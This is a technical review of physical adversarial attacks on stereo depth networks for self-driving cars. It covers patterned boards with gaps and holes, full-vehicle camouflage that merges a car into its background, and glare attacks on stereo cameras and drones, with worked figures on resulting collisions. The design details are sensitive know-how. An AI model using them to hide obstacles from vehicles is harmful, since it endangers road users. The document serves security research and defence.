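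*DepthVanish* presents its attack as the first to fool deep stereo networks both in image files and in the physical world. That claim is debatable because Liu and colleagues cite an earlier printed patch, from *Physical Attack for Stereo Matching* (2024), though they note it was only for static images.

### What a pattern loses in print

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel directly, but how a printed board appears in the image depends on where the car is. With KITTI's cameras, one pixel covers about 7 mm of a board 5 m away and 28 mm of one 20 m away, so the finest detail in a pattern designed for 5 m blurs together long before 20 m. Turning the board by 45° narrows its image by about 30% and gives its left and right edges different disparities. Sunlight, shade and printer inks can shift colours by far more than the 5 to 15 brightness levels that image-wide attacks use.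 Both cameras also photograph the same print, so the attacker can't add different noise to each image.

A pattern loses most of its effect when it is confined to a patch, even before it is printed. *DepthVanish* pasted the patterns of Wong and colleagues and of Berger and colleagues into KITTI scenes as patches, and they hid only 2% to 8% of the patch from five networks. *DepthVanish* acknowledges that this comparison isn't quite fair, because those patterns weren't designed as patches.

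### Why repeated tiles match in several places

A picket in the left image of a fence looks like every picket in the right one. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, the matching cost C at pixel x is nearly the same for a whole series of disparities:

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns), \qquad n = \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

*CNN-based Cost Volume Analysis as Confidence Measure for Dense Matching* (2019) describes the result as a cost curve with no distinct lowest point. Blank walls also produce such a curve, but every match on them is equally poor. According to *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025), a repeated pattern produces several good matches, only one of which is correct.

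The false distances follow from the geometry. A tile w metres wide, on a board at distance Z, spans s = fw/Z pixels, and the board's true disparity is d = fb/Z. If the network slips by n tiles towards smaller disparities, the board appears at

$$Z_n = \frac{f\,b}{d - ns} = Z \cdot \frac{b}{b - nw}$$

The boards in *DepthVanish* were 1.26 m wide with five tiles across, so each tile was about 25 cm wide. At 5 m from KITTI's cameras, such a board has a disparity of 78 pixels. If the stereo matching is off by one tile, the disparity can fall to 42 pixels, which makes the board appear 9.4 m away. If it is off by two tiles in the same direction, the disparity falls to 5 pixels and the board appears 75 m away. An error of one tile in the other direction makes it appear 3.4 m away.

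The ratio of false to true distance stays the same as the car approaches, because the tiles' size in the image and the disparity grow in proportion. Turning the board changes the false distances but doesn't remove them, and shade darkens all the tiles equally. This is probably why repeated patterns survive printing better than fine noise does.

Engineers also see this problem with repetitive patterns on ordinary objects. Zhao, Nie and colleagues show in *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel RealSense Depth Cameras D400 Series* how a ventilation louvre and a camping mat produce false depths, which can make a machine react to "ghost objects" nearer than the real one. Adjusting the cameras' settings for census comparison, the method that Cheng and colleagues used as a defence, can reduce these errors. Liu and colleagues also tried one of their patterns on three conventional algorithms,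 including semi-global matching, and their pictures show severe distortion in the patch area. Repetition makes the evidence for the true match ambiguous, whereas Cheng and colleagues had shown networks failing even when the images still gave good evidence for it.

*The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* points out that only the true match lines up both ends of a fence. Berger and colleagues' tiles covered the whole image, so they had no ends to line up. A network that uses wide context can find the right match for a small board from its edges. That may be why RAFT-Stereo estimated the distance to a simply tiled board as 7.1 m when the true distance was 7 m.

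### Gaps between the tiles

The main finding of *DepthVanish* is that blank gaps between the tiles make the pattern far more effective. With the board at 7 m, horizontal gaps moved RAFT-Stereo's estimate only to 7.2 m, but vertical gaps moved it to 12.7 m and a grid of both moved it to 14.1 m. Vertical gaps presumably have more effect because they interrupt the rows the network searches along. With the board at 23 m, the grid pushed the estimate past 40 m.

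These figures fit a slip of one tile rather well. If the test boards had tiles of about 25 cm, the formula gives 13 m for a board at 7 m and 43 m for one at 23 m. The formula doesn't explain why the gaps cause the slip. The designers say that gaps amplify the ambiguity but acknowledge that they haven't explored the underlying theory.

Fixed gaps had little effect when the board was close to the camera, and their effect varied considerably with the layout. The designers therefore optimised the gaps along with the texture. Like Berger and colleagues, they adjusted a single tile and copied it across the board. They used two penalties to shape the tile. One pushes every value towards black or white, which creates sharp borders. The other discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, which produces solid areas of black and white. Because the gaps are part of the tile, the pattern still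 repeats regularly. Removing the first penalty or weakening the second made the attack much less effective.

The aim was a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. The tests used 40 KITTI pairs with the board at 5 m. They covered RAFT-Stereo, the three older networks and STTR, a stereo transformer that compares every pixel in a row of one image with every pixel in the same row of the other.

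| Network | Patch area hidden, fixed gaps | Patch area hidden, optimised gaps | Mean disparity error, optimised gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.35% | 55.30% | 50.71 pixels |
| DeepPruner | 55.39% | 97.07% | 67.19 pixels |
| AANet | 60.59% | 66.42% | 56.54 pixels |
| RAFT-Stereo | 40.09% | 89.31% | 66.01 pixels |
| STTR | 5.23% | 92.38% | 69.25 pixels |

If every error made the board look farther away, RAFT-Stereo's average error would leave 12 of the board's 78 pixels of disparity and place the board at about 33 m. STTR's average error would place it at about 45 m. The designers call the three older networks easily disturbed, yet PSMNet and AANet lost less of the board's disparity than the two newer networks.

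A pixel counts as hidden only if its estimated distance is at least some multiple of the true distance, but the paper doesn't give the multiple. With fixed gaps, PSMNet had a mean error of 48 pixels, yet only 3.35% of the patch counted as hidden. Either most of those errors made the board look too near, or an estimate of around 13 m for a board at 5 m was not far enough to count.

The attack gave similar results on four sets of 40 image pairs from another driving dataset, recorded in sun, cloud, rain and fog. It also worked with boards of other sizes and at simulated distances from 5 to 21 m. *DepthVanish* illustrates transfer between networks with example pictures, in which a patch made for PSMNet strongly affects the other four networks. It also reports some weaker transfer results on KITTI.

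### Boards in front of a phone and a depth camera

For the physical test, the designers printed the patches, mounted them on a white board and photographed them with an iPhone. They had no stereo camera for colour images, so they took the left picture, moved the phone 30 cm and took the right one. All five networks generally placed the patch too far away, though the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. The designers attribute the difference to changes in the light and the imprecise way they took the pictures. Imprecise alignment can also cause matching errors without any attack, so it's unclear how much of the error the patch caused.

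They then pointed an Intel RealSense D435i, an off-the-shelf depth camera, at patches made for each of the five networks. The patches disrupted its depth images, and one kept working when they tilted and turned it by 15° and 45°. For both cameras, they show only pictures and give no error figures, measured distances or number of scenes.

The RealSense result is weak evidence about driving. According to *D435/D435i on robot*, a RealSense support thread, the camera's accuracy starts to drift noticeably beyond 3 m. Its lenses are only 5 cm apart. When tiles are wider than that gap, a match that slips to a neighbouring tile can only make the board look nearer, as with the ghost objects in Intel's guide. Finer stripes within a tile could still create false matches that make it look farther away, but the camera may well fail differently from RAFT-Stereo on KITTI.

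### Four stages and nine networks

Liu and colleagues first asked whether patches optimised pixel by pixel could work on a road. They built a framework that can attack any of the four stages of a stereo network. At the first stage, the patch increases the difference between the left and right features. At the cost volume and cost aggregation stages, it pushes each pixel's disparity probabilities towards a curve with several peaks, so that the true match no longer dominates. At the last stage, it maximises the disparity error. They optimised each patch over the 200 training pairs of KITTI 2015.

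The paper describes patches made for nine networks, from PSMNet to RAFT-Stereo, Mocha and MonSter, each tested on the other eight networks, for 72 combinations. The tests used KITTI's 200 test pairs, for which KITTI withholds the correct disparities. The values used to place and score the patches must therefore have come from elsewhere, but the paper doesn't identify the source. Each patch filled about 9% of the image, as a board 1 m high and 2 m wide would from 5 m away.

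| Method | Combinations with under 10% error | The same, with a repeated tile | Combinations with over 50% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, feature extraction | 85% | 19% | 3% |
| Pixels, cost volume | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| Pixels, cost aggregation | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Pixels, disparity regression | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| Pattern search | 0% | – | 60% |

Attacking all four stages together transferred no better than attacking the features alone. The cost volume attack tries to produce the several peaks that a fence produces without any optimisation. The optimised patches rarely worked on another network, perhaps because the attack works through the weights of one network, whereas a fence changes the images, which are the same for every network.

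The third column shows an extra test in which Liu and colleagues optimised a single tile and repeated it across the patch. The share of combinations in which the attack almost completely failed to transfer fell from at least 85% to between 19% and 29%. Much of the gain over earlier attacks therefore comes from repetition, and less comes from abandoning pixel optimisation than the paper's title suggests.

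### Choosing patterns instead of pixels

PatchHunter designs a patch by choosing an option for each of nine visual attributes: outline, holes, repetition, brightness, colours, texture, fineness, direction and blur. There are about 44,000 possible combinations. It pastes each patch it tries into random scenes and scores it by how much of the patch the network gets wrong. It uses these scores to improve its choices through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

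The search takes 800 trials, less than 2% of the possible combinations. A genetic algorithm, which makes new combinations from successful ones, did about as well on PSMNet and somewhat worse on LightStereo. Effective patterns are evidently not rare, at least among these combinations.

On recorded KITTI scenes, networks estimated the wrong depth for 62% to 90% of the patch when it carried a pattern chosen for them. PSMNet's error was 84%, compared with 70% for the patch optimised on its features with full access to its weights. When Liu and colleagues applied the patterns to other networks, the depth was wrong for more than half the patch in 60% of combinations. Searching for a pattern on several networks at once often increased the error. For example, a pattern chosen for PSMNet alone caused an error of 33% in Mocha, while one chosen for PSMNet and two other networks caused 70%.

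In Liu and colleagues' table, only five of the nine patterns combine dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, although they write that all the patterns do. The pattern for Mocha, which had the highest error, has no holes, and the one for Unimatch has no repeated blocks. All nine patterns do have regular repetition, since evenly spaced holes also repeat.

They explain the holes by the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually have similar disparities. Openings in a board break up its surface and, on a real road, show a background at another distance. In tests on three networks, changing any one of the three traits weakened the attack. But a patch with all three can still fail: when each block had a black-to-white gradient, the error in StereoBase ranged from 2.7% to 71.5% depending only on the gradient's direction.

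Two of the chosen patterns are plain white with holes, and a third is plain black with holes. They look much like a garden trellis, so ordinary objects could cause some of these errors without an attacker.

### Results in a simulator and on a real vehicle

Liu and colleagues ran controlled tests in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the exact depth of every pixel. A simulated car approached each patch from 10 m to 2 m in four scenes, producing about 170 image pairs per scene. The patterns caused errors of 41% to 76% in the networks they were chosen for. In a suburban scene, the error stayed above 20% at 8 to 10 m, with the patch turned by 45°, and in heavy rain and fog.

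In the real-world test, a small unmanned vehicle drove towards two boards of about 1 m² each, again from 10 m to 2 m. Its cameras were 30 cm apart and 1.8 m above the ground. One board carried a repeated pattern with dense holes. The other carried a pixel-optimised patch, strengthened by repeating a single tile and by training it under random changes of view. Each run produced about 144 image pairs, and the test was repeated with the boards swapped. The target networks were Mocha and MonSter.

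| Condition | Error on pixel-optimised patch | Error on patterned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| 4–6 m | 7.2% | 67.2% |
| 6–8 m | 3.9% | 37.3% |
| 8–10 m | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Normal daylight | 20.8% | 70.2% |
| Shade | 4.6% | 42.8% |
| Direct noon sun | 3.0% | 40.7% |
| Turned 30° to either side | 12.1–19.2% | 60.6–64.3% |
| Turned 45° to either side | 2.2–3.8% | 54.7–57.0% |

Changes in distance, light and angle weakened the optimised patch, even though it had repeated tiles and special training. The patterned patch held up much better, but its effect also shrank quickly with distance. At 8 to 10 m, the networks estimated depth correctly over more than three quarters of the patch, and nobody tested it from farther away.

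The vehicle had no lidar to measure true distances, so Liu and colleagues created reference values by painting over both boards in the images with plain, unusual colours and running the same network again. The scores therefore show how much the pattern changed the network's output, not how far that output was from a measured distance. This is a reasonable substitute if the network estimates the depth of a plain board correctly, which they say it did.

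Smaller differences between the boards are hard to interpret. Boards with dense holes caused an error of 63%, and those with sparse holes 59%. A board one third of the full size caused a larger error than the full-size board (71% against 60%), but a board two thirds of the full size caused a smaller one (52%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a small board offers fewer matching cues and that a few wrong pixels make up more of its area. But frames from the same approach closely resemble each other, so these differences could also be due to chance variation between runs.

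### What the attacker needs, and what counts as success

The attack in *DepthVanish* uses the gradients of a known network, so an attacker would need the car's own network or have to rely on the patch transferring from another one. The attack by Liu and colleagues needs only a network's outputs. They argue that an attacker could get these from a car of the same model, and cite a hacker who extracted depth estimates from a Tesla in 2021. An attacker who can't get them can search for a patch on a public network instead, and Liu and colleagues document transfer far better than *DepthVanish* does.

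Both patches are about a metre across, with repeated shapes that anyone on the road would see. PatchHunter's plainer patterns might pass for a fence panel, but neither study surveyed people about what they noticed. The pattern on a flat board also can't be seen edge-on. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* by covering a whole vehicle.

The success rates are not comparable because the two studies define success differently. In *DepthVanish*, a pixel counts as a success only if it appears several times too far away, which is close to what hiding an obstacle requires. Liu and colleagues count any disparity error above 3 pixels and 5%, in either direction. With KITTI's cameras, estimating 5.3 m for a board at 5 m is enough. Their 90% success rate could therefore include many errors that a driver would never notice, or that make the car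 brake too early. Their mean errors exceeded 3 pixels in every transfer test on KITTI, so the effects were not trivial, but they were much smaller than the 51 to 69 pixels in *DepthVanish*, where the attacker had the network's weights. The errors in *DepthVanish* are more dangerous, but there is better evidence that PatchHunter works on a real road.

### Training on the patterns

*DepthVanish* tests no defences, but it suggests combining stereo with other ways of measuring depth, training stereo models on similar patches and watching for implausible changes in the depth map.

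Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on random patterns that all had dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges. They then tested the networks on the old patterns and ran a new search against each one:

| Error on the patch | PSMNet | RAFT-Stereo | Mocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84.2% | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| After, old pattern | 1.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| After, new search | 33.7% | 30.8% | 28.5% |

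The paper emphasises that the defence gives limited protection against new patterns, such as a chessboard texture with sparse holes. But the new search is an adaptive attack, and the defence reduced its effect by 60% to 68%, which is better than the paper's wording suggests. An attacker could do more damage by giving the search new options. The fine-tuned networks had errors of 2.3% to 5.5% on clean images, but without matching figures from before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much accuracy they lost.

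Intel's depth cameras use a simpler safeguard: they compare the best match with the second best and report no depth if the two are too similar. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, making this check stricter replaced a false surface with missing readings, while changing the census settings instead removed it. They caution that the results depend heavily on the scene. Neither patch study reports testing such a check, although the D435i in *DepthVanish* has one built in.

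## Camouflage covering a whole vehicle

A flat board can fool a stereo camera only while the camera sees its printed side. Attacks on other vision systems had already avoided this limit by covering whole vehicles. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this to hide cars from object detectors. They argued that a patch covers only a flat part of the body, so it fails when the viewpoint changes or the car is far away or partly hidden. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on networks that estimate depth from one camera.

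Zhao and colleagues extended whole-vehicle camouflage to stereo in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. The only physical vehicle they tested was a 1:30 scale model, so "full-scale" evidently refers to how much of the vehicle the camouflage covers.

When a texture covers the whole vehicle, cameras can see part of it from any direction, but the size of the depth error also depends on how the texture is designed. Zheng and colleagues covered a simulated car with each of four older patch patterns, and the average depth error of Monodepth2, a single-camera network, was at most 6.9 m. A texture optimised on the car's surface from many viewpoints caused an average error of 12.8 m. They attribute much of the difference to the older patterns warping on the car's curved body.

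### One car drawn into two pictures

An attacker optimises such a texture using rendered images of the car covered in it. For a single camera, the images only need to be plausible, but a stereo pair must also have the correct disparity at every point on the car's body.

With KITTI's cameras, the rear of a car 10 m ahead has a disparity of 39 pixels, while its front, 4.5 m further away, has a disparity of 27. Shifting one picture of the car sideways by a fixed amount would therefore make the car appear flat. The two cameras also view the car from directions about 3° apart, so each captures a strip of bodywork that the other doesn't.

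Zhao and colleagues start from a KITTI image pair that contains a vehicle. A 3D detector estimates the vehicle's position, size and heading. They then work out where each camera stands relative to the vehicle's centre, as a distance, an elevation and an azimuth. With c for the camera's position and t for the vehicle's centre, the azimuth is

$$\text{azimuth} = \arctan\frac{c_x - t_x}{c_z - t_z}$$

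where x runs sideways and z forwards. The two cameras have different values of $c_x$ and so different angles. The renderer draws the same textured model once for each camera, and the software pastes the two drawings over the original vehicle. Every step passes gradients, so the attacker can trace an error in the disparity map back to the colours on the bodywork.

These angles determine which parts of the car each camera sees, but they do not produce the disparity, because the virtual camera always points at the vehicle's centre and so puts the car in the middle of both renderings. The disparity must come from where the software pastes the renderings, a step the paper covers in a line or two.

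Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier physical attacks for assuming a direct shift between the left and right views. The criticism is only partly fair to Cheng and colleagues, who shifted their pattern by the true disparity at each point, so that it followed the slope of the surface. But their method could not show how the same paint would look from a new viewpoint, and it computed a new pattern for every image pair.

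### Matching the surroundings

An attack that only maximises disparity error usually makes a car look much too near, which makes it more conspicuous. Zheng and colleagues instead pushed the whole car's estimated depth towards infinity, which hides the car but can leave a car-shaped hole in the depth map. Zhao and colleagues' "merging" attack gives the car the estimated depth of whatever surrounds it in the image.

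That depth changes with height. If a camera is H metres above a flat road, a point at height h on a car at distance Z appears in the same image row as a piece of road at distance

$$Z_{road} = Z\,\frac{H}{H - h}$$

When a camera is 1.65 m above the road and a car is 10 m ahead, the road visible beside the car is farther away at points higher on the car. The road is 14 m away beside a point 0.5 m up (the bumper), 25 m away beside a point 1 m up, and 66 m away beside a point 1.4 m up (near the roof). A car whose depth was estimated as infinite would therefore stand out most near its wheels, where the road beside it is close.

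The method approximates this gradient with two regions. It takes a band of background around the car's outline, computes the band's average depth, and finds the points on the left and right of the outline whose depths are closest to that average. A line through them divides the car into an upper and a lower part. The objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{merge} = \big(\bar d_{car}^{\,up} - \bar d_{bg}^{\,up}\big)^2 + \big(\bar d_{car}^{\,low} - \bar d_{bg}^{\,low}\big)^2$$

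where each $\bar d$ is an average over the upper or lower part of the car (car) or of the surrounding band (bg). Further terms favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

The attack therefore aims for a specific error, often smaller than the largest the network could make. The estimated depth of the lower part of the car hardly needs to change. Matching a region's average could, in principle, leave half of the region too near and the other half too far, so Zhao and colleagues check the result pixel by pixel.

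Their main score, the hiding error, is the share of the vehicle's pixels whose estimated depth differs from the average background depth in the same row by more than 20. Lower scores mean better hiding. A second score, coverage, is the share of the vehicle where the texture changed the estimate at all. They tested the rendering and the merging objective separately:

| Version of the attack | Hiding error | Coverage |
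|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 68.5% | 1.5% |
| Merging objective, left camera's viewpoint used for both images | 66.5% | 1.9% |
| Stereo rendering, car pushed towards infinity | 41.1% | 51.5% |
| Both components | 5.8% | 57.3% |

Without stereo rendering, the texture had almost no effect, whatever the objective. This is the best evidence in the paper that an attacker has to model the disparity. A texture optimised on image pairs that no stereo camera could capture apparently exploits errors that occur only with such pairs. If the car was also drawn at the same position in both images, it would have had zero disparity during optimisation and looked infinitely far away even before the attack began.

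The merging objective changed only slightly more of the vehicle than the push towards infinity did, but the changed pixels were much closer in depth to the background. This comparison is biased towards merging, because the hiding error measures what merging optimises. The ablation doesn't include collision results, so it can't show that a merged car is more dangerous than one at infinity. However, a merged car should be harder for a monitor to detect, because it leaves no hole in the depth map.

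Reversing the attack's goal makes the vehicle look too near. On the five networks below, this version changed the estimate over 41% to 46% of the vehicle, with an average shift of 15 to 16. If the unit is pixels of disparity, as the formula suggests, a car 20 m away would appear to be about 11 m away.

### Results in the simulator

Zhao and colleagues optimised their textures on KITTI images and tested them on vehicles in CARLA, the driving simulator Liu and colleagues also used. They attacked PSMNet, GANet, RAFT-Stereo, CREStereo and AnyStereo, a 2024 network that refines its estimate repeatedly. They compared their textures with ordinary paint, random noise, Cheng and colleagues' attack and the flat patch from *Physical Attack for Stereo Matching*.

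| Network | Hiding error, ordinary paint | Hiding error, flat patch | Hiding error, Cheng and colleagues | Hiding error, camouflage | Coverage, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 63.1% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 5.8% | 55.3% |
| GANet | 64.1% | 41.1% | 44.9% | 6.9% | 58.8% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 78.6% | 50.2% | 61.4% | 8.2% | 57.1% |
| CREStereo | 67.7% | 43.1% | 44.4% | 7.1% | 59.8% |
| AnyStereo | 57.2% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 5.6% | 57.6% |

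Random noise was about as ineffective as ordinary paint, so the camouflage's effect depends on its particular pattern. The camouflage also caused collisions when Zhao and colleagues connected the networks to driving software.

The size of the advantage is less certain. One baseline is a small, faint patch that Cheng and colleagues never meant as vehicle paint, and the other is an early printed patch. The comparison omits both of the stronger patch attacks from 2025. Both scores also cover the whole vehicle, which puts a small patch at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison is with the full-body texture in the ablation that pushed the car's estimated distance towards infinity, which had a hiding error of 41.1%.

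The paper doesn't give a unit for the threshold of 20. The unit can hardly be pixels of disparity with cameras like KITTI's, because a car 24 m away has a disparity of only 16, but 40% of such a car exceeded the threshold in the physical test. If the unit is metres, the tolerance is so loose that a car correctly estimated at 15 m would count as merged with a wall at 34 m. This would help explain why 21% to 43% of an ordinary car already counts as merged.

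The two scores are also hard to reconcile for RAFT-Stereo. The merged share of the vehicle rose from 21.4% to 91.8%, so the estimate must have changed for at least 70% of the vehicle's pixels, but the reported coverage is 57.1%. An undisclosed tolerance in the coverage score or a change in the estimated background depth could explain the difference.

### Distance, angle and transfer

The camouflage lost some of its effect with distance, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to lower visual resolution:

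| Distance | Hiding error, ordinary paint | Hiding error, camouflage | Coverage, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 m | 68.4% | 5.8% | 58.5% |
| 9–15 m | 62.8% | 6.9% | 53.2% |
| 15–20 m | 48.1% | 8.4% | 46.8% |

The hiding error understates this decline, because the error for ordinary paint also falls as the car gets closer to its background. The camouflage gave an error 63 percentage points lower than ordinary paint did at the shortest range, and 40 points lower at the longest. It still kept much more of its effect over distance than the patterned board in Liu and colleagues' road test, which had lost most of its effect by 8 to 10 m, although that test measured the effect differently.

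The hiding error stayed between 5.0% and 6.5% across twelve headings spaced 30° apart. Coverage was highest from the sides, at up to 59.5%, and lowest from the front and back, at about 50%. The flat patch showed the opposite pattern, with coverage falling from 14.4% at one end of the vehicle to 9.4% at one side.

These figures support the case for full coverage, but they don't show a flat patch failing abruptly as the car turns. The patch was weak from every direction, with a hiding error that varied only between 46% and 52%. It worked about equally well from both ends of the vehicle, which a single board can't do, so the researchers must have put it on more than one side.

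In the worst weather Zhao and colleagues simulated, the camouflage still had a hiding error of 9.1% and a coverage of 46.3%. It also transferred between networks. A texture optimised on PSMNet gave a hiding error of 8.7% on GANet and 12.8% on RAFT-Stereo, not much worse than textures made for those networks. They describe the transfer to RAFT-Stereo as relatively weak and suggest that the network's repeated refinement is the reason.

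This is hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose pixel-optimised patches rarely transferred to other networks. A texture trained on a curved body from many viewpoints may depend less on the peculiarities of one network. The loose threshold may also hide some of the attack's loss of effectiveness on other networks. Testing the camouflage with the D1 error, as Liu and colleagues did with their patches, would help to explain the difference.

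### A model car and real cameras

All of these comparisons, including those between networks, used rendered vehicles. For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues 3D-printed a sedan at 1:30 scale, applied the texture and took 300 stereo pairs with two iPhones.

| Condition | Hiding error, ordinary paint | Hiding error, camouflage | Coverage, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 48.1% | 8.7% | 51.9% |
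| Sunset | 53.6% | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Side view | 55.7% | 7.1% | 58.1% |
| Front view | 51.3% | 8.5% | 52.0% |
| 12 m | 51.7% | 7.4% | 50.4% |
| 24 m | 40.2% | 9.5% | 46.7% |

The camouflage clearly survived printing and real light, with scores close to those in the simulator. The table doesn't say which network produced them.

The distances are almost certainly scaled. A 1:30 model sedan is about 6 cm wide and would be fewer than 4 pixels wide in a KITTI image from 12 m away, so the model was probably 40 and 80 cm from the phones. At that scale, the 54 cm between KITTI's cameras becomes 1.8 cm, which is hard to arrange with phones nearly 8 cm wide. Zhao and colleagues write that the phones emulated KITTI's setup, but they don't give the spacing.

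Scale matters more for stereo than for a single camera, because disparity depends on actual distance. Zheng and colleagues used a 1:24 model in their own physical test, and their single-camera network misjudged its depth by about 10 m, as if it were a full-size vehicle. Neither scale-model test covers the gloss of real car paint, dirt, or the windows, lights and number plate that must stay uncovered on a usable car.

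Researchers have since printed camouflage for a full-size car, but to attack a system that doesn't use stereo matching. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered an Audi and photographed it with several cameras like the outward-facing ones around a self-driving car. The networks they attacked combine such views into a map of the surroundings seen from above. Networks not used to design the camouflage failed to detect, on average, 51% of the camouflaged cars that they had detected in normal paint. Printing life-size camouflage is therefore practical, but this result doesn't show how well it would fool stereo matching.

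Simulated results call for caution. Lyu and colleagues also found that networks trained on real photographs became much less accurate on CARLA's images before any attack, so they retrained the networks on 500 simulated samples. Stereo networks may lose less accuracy, since most are first trained on synthetic scenes. But Zhao and colleagues don't report their networks' disparity error in CARLA without an attack, so it is unclear how accurate the networks were to begin with.

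### Untested defences and newer networks

Zhao and colleagues report no tests of defences, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest a defence to try: training on simulated bad weather. Their texture caused an average error of 12.8 m in Monodepth2 but only 2.2 m in RobustDepth, which had been trained this way. It is unknown whether the same training would protect a stereo network. An attacker could also include simulated bad weather when optimising the texture, as Zheng and colleagues already did.

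The five targets also date from 2018 to 2024. *ExStereo* (2026) describes a later shift to networks such as FoundationStereo, which also draw on single-image depth networks. Such a network might recognise a car by its shape when the stereo matching fails. But full-body textures also fool single-image networks, so an attacker could try to mislead both the matching and the single-image network with the same paint.

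## From a wrong disparity to a wrong driving decision

Most of the results so far are errors in a disparity map, which affects the car's braking only indirectly. The driving software turns disparities into objects, tracks those objects over time and chooses a speed, and an error can grow or disappear during these steps.

### From camera to brakes

The software first converts each disparity into a distance Z and then places the point in space. If the point lies in image column u and the centre of the image is column $u_0$, its sideways position is

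$$X = \frac{(u - u_0)\,Z}{f}$$

A wrong distance therefore also shifts an object's apparent position sideways. Suppose a parked car is 40 m ahead and 7 m to the right. If an attack makes it appear 10 m ahead, it also appears only 1.75 m to the right, at the edge of the driver's own lane. Now suppose a pedestrian is 40 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right. If an attack makes the pedestrian appear 68 m ahead, the pedestrian also appears 2.6 m to the right, outside the lane.

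The next step groups the points into objects. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) takes the median depth over an object's outline, which barely changes until the errors cover about half of the object. Other methods are more sensitive to errors, and Sun and colleagues' attack removed most of a stereo car detector's 3D precision. A tracker then links each object across frames and estimates its speed, and a planner uses the result to decide whether to brake or steer. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that these stages pass on their outputs with little human oversight, so a perception error can grow into a failure of the whole system.

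### A stationary car that looks too far away

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary one. If the system needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$20 \cdot 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 6} \approx 43 \text{ m}$$

A self-driving car 40 m from a stationary car should already be braking. At that distance, the stationary car has a disparity of 9.7 pixels with KITTI's cameras. If an attack reduces the disparity by 4 pixels, the stationary car appears to be about 68 m away, and braking seems unnecessary for another 25 m.

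What happens next depends on how the error changes during the approach. It could stay at 4 pixels, or the apparent distance could stay at 1.7 times the true one, as it would if the match slipped by one tile of a repeated pattern:

| True distance | Apparent distance, 4 pixels lost | Apparent distance, constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 157 m | 102 m |
| 40 m | 68 m | 68 m |
| 30 m | 43 m | 51 m |
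| 20 m | 25 m | 34 m |
| 10 m | 11 m | 17 m |

If the planner reacts when the apparent distance falls to 43 m, the true distance is then 30 m in the first case, and the vehicle hits the stationary car at about 13 m/s (46 km/h). In the second case, the true distance is just over 25 m, and the vehicle hits the car at about 15 m/s (53 km/h).

A tracker may change this outcome. If the attack removes a constant 4 pixels of disparity, then when the parked car is 40 m away, its apparent distance shrinks by about 58 m per second, and it seems to be driving towards the camera at 38 m/s. Dividing the apparent distance by this closing speed of 58 m/s gives a time to collision of 1.2 s instead of the true 2 s, so a planner that brakes according to time to collision would brake too early. If the attack instead reduces disparity by a constant ratio, apparent distance and closing speed grow by the same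 factor, and the time to collision is correct. An attack that makes a car blend into its background, like Zhao and colleagues' camouflage, is more dangerous in this respect, because it may leave the tracker with no separate object to follow.

The attack must also work at the distance where the car has to decide whether to brake. Liu and colleagues tested their printed patterns at distances from 10 m to 2 m. Under the same assumptions about reaction and braking, a car can stop within 10 m only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it must start braking before it reaches the range they tested. The simulator results for the camouflage extend to 20 m, which is the stopping distance from about 46 km/h.

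### An empty road that looks blocked

Errors that make objects seem closer than they are cause the car to brake unnecessarily. Berger and colleagues' universal patterns, for example, reduced the estimated distance to the background from about 100 m to about 4 m. The main danger is then being hit by the car behind. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, but the following driver takes 1.5 s to react, that driver needs a gap of 30 m to avoid a collision.

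Needless braking may be easier to cause than a missed obstacle. An attack that hides an obstacle has to keep working until it is too late to stop, whereas a false obstacle only has to last long enough for the planner to accept it. Many systems wait for several consistent frames before they brake hard, which filters out brief errors but also delays the response to real obstacles.

### Lights and scratches against complete products

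In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested false obstacles on complete products. They shone two bright lights at a stereo camera, creating strong glare in both images. The matching software paired the glare of one light with the glare of the other and reported an object where there was none. In a second version of the attack, the software paired the faint reflections that bright light produces inside a lens. Neither version needs access to the camera's software or knowledge of how it works.

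Both versions of the attack produced false depths on two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. Against the drone, the attacks worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day, and the false obstacles appeared between 0.5 and 16 m away. The drone reacts only to obstacles within 6 m, so the false obstacle produced from the longest range was too far away to affect it. With the lights at their standard brightness, 13 m was the greatest distance from which an attack produced a false obstacle close enough for the drone to react.

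Zhou and colleagues give no overall success rate. They tried each arrangement of the lights three times at each distance, so the results are better evidence that the attack can work than of how reliably it works.

In flight, the drone stopped 7 m from the lights while its pilot was still pushing it forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off its path. When images from the attack were fed to three stereo networks, DispNet, PSMNet and AANet, the glare fooled all three. The reflections fooled all but AANet, which may have smoothed them away.

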